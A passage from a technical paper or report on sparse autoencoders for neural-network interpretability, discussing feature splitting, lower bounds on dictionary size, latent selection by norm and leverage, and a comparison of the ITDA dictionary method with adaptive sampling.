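Suppose a feature takes values all around a circle and the autoencoder may use only one latent per token for it. The error stays below 10% of the radius only if the latent's direction is within 5.7 degrees of the activation, so covering the circle takes 32 latents. If two latents may fire together, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough for zero error.

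Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature with d dimensions, a budget of k < d active directions and a permitted error ε, the number of directions is at least a constant times

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where t is the size of the activation. With six dimensions and two active directions the exponent is 2, so reducing the error tenfold raises this lower bound a hundredfold.

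They also prove that a penalty on activations favours extra directions even when the budget is not binding. For example, in two dimensions, an activation of size 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions incurs a penalty of $\sqrt2$ if those two share it, but only 1 if a third direction points straight at it. The proof does not cover TopK designs, which have no such penalty. This agrees with the counts above, where the ReLU design has more than ten times as many near-duplicates as TopK.

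In Mistral-7B, 77 latents of a standard autoencoder were selected by their response to month names. The 12 most important supplied 28% of the group's activation. The proposed autoencoder, which gives each unit a small subspace instead of one direction, had eight units that responded to month names, and two of them supplied 67% of that group's activation.

Splitting can turn a common feature into many rare latents. In the circle example, a feature present on 3.2% of tokens becomes 32 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have a thirty-second of the energy. A norm filter may drop all 32 while keeping a strong unsplit feature that is ten times rarer than the original. Leverage does not correct this. If only one of the 32 fires on each token, their columns in Z are orthogonal, and each has a low ridge score because it has little energy. The latents' descriptions look redundant and their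 directions in D are nearly parallel to their neighbours', but their activations in Z are not redundant.

A selector could avoid the problem by first grouping latents with similar directions, then scoring each group by its total energy. The circle would then be scored on its full energy. But grouping needs a similarity threshold, and setting it too low would merge concepts that an analyst wants to keep apart.

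### ITDA as a relative of adaptive sampling

ITDA, a method by Leask and colleagues, is the closest thing to adaptive sampling in practice. It adds a token's activation vector to its dictionary whenever the squared reconstruction error exceeds a threshold τ. It works on tokens instead of latents, and differs from adaptive sampling in three other ways.

ITDA makes no random draws. It adds a vector to its dictionary only when the vector's error is above the threshold, so the result depends on the order of the text. Adaptive sampling could pick a vector above or below the threshold, with probability proportional to its error.

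ITDA also defines error differently from adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling projects onto the span of everything chosen so far, so for activation vectors of width 768 the error reaches zero after at most 768 independent choices. ITDA allows each token only a fixed number of dictionary entries, so the error stays positive for many tokens and the dictionary can grow far beyond 768.

Finally, the two methods fix different quantities. Adaptive sampling sets the number of choices and bounds the total error. ITDA sets the error and leaves the size of the dictionary open. Apart from the removal of near-duplicates, every training token ends up with some sparse code whose squared error is at most τ. Either the dictionary could already reconstruct it that well, and adding entries later cannot make the best code worse, or the token's own vector went into the dictionary. (The greedy search that ITDA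 uses may miss the best code.)

This guarantee applies to each token, regardless of how often a feature fires. In the earlier example, norm sampling could entirely lose the latent that fires once with energy 25. With τ below 25, ITDA would add an entry for that token unless existing entries could already reconstruct most of the latent's contribution. The guarantee does not cover a rare feature whose contribution is below τ, however often the threshold is met on other tokens.

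Like other squared measures, the threshold is biased towards long vectors. A vector of length 10 with 1% of its squared length unexplained has the same error as a vector of length 1 with nothing explained. Dividing the error by the vector's squared length would remove this bias.

ITDA can add copies for the same reason that a single round of adaptive sampling can. ITDA processes tokens in batches, so two similar tokens in the same batch may both be badly reconstructed and both get an entry. Leask and colleagues remove the copies afterwards.

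Training takes little compute because it does not use gradient descent. A million tokens were enough to match autoencoders trained on hundreds of millions, and a single consumer graphics card was enough even for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the dictionary takes more compute than running an encoder of the same size. With 16,384 entries of width 768, 40 of them used per token, a direct search takes about 5 × 10⁸ multiplications per token, 40 times as many as the encoder.

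ITDA's automated interpretability scores were comparable to those of sparse autoencoders. One possible cause of its poor reconstruction on Gemma 2 is that each dictionary entry is a whole activation vector. An entry added because of a rare feature also contains every other feature that was active on that token, so using it to reconstruct another activation adds those features too.
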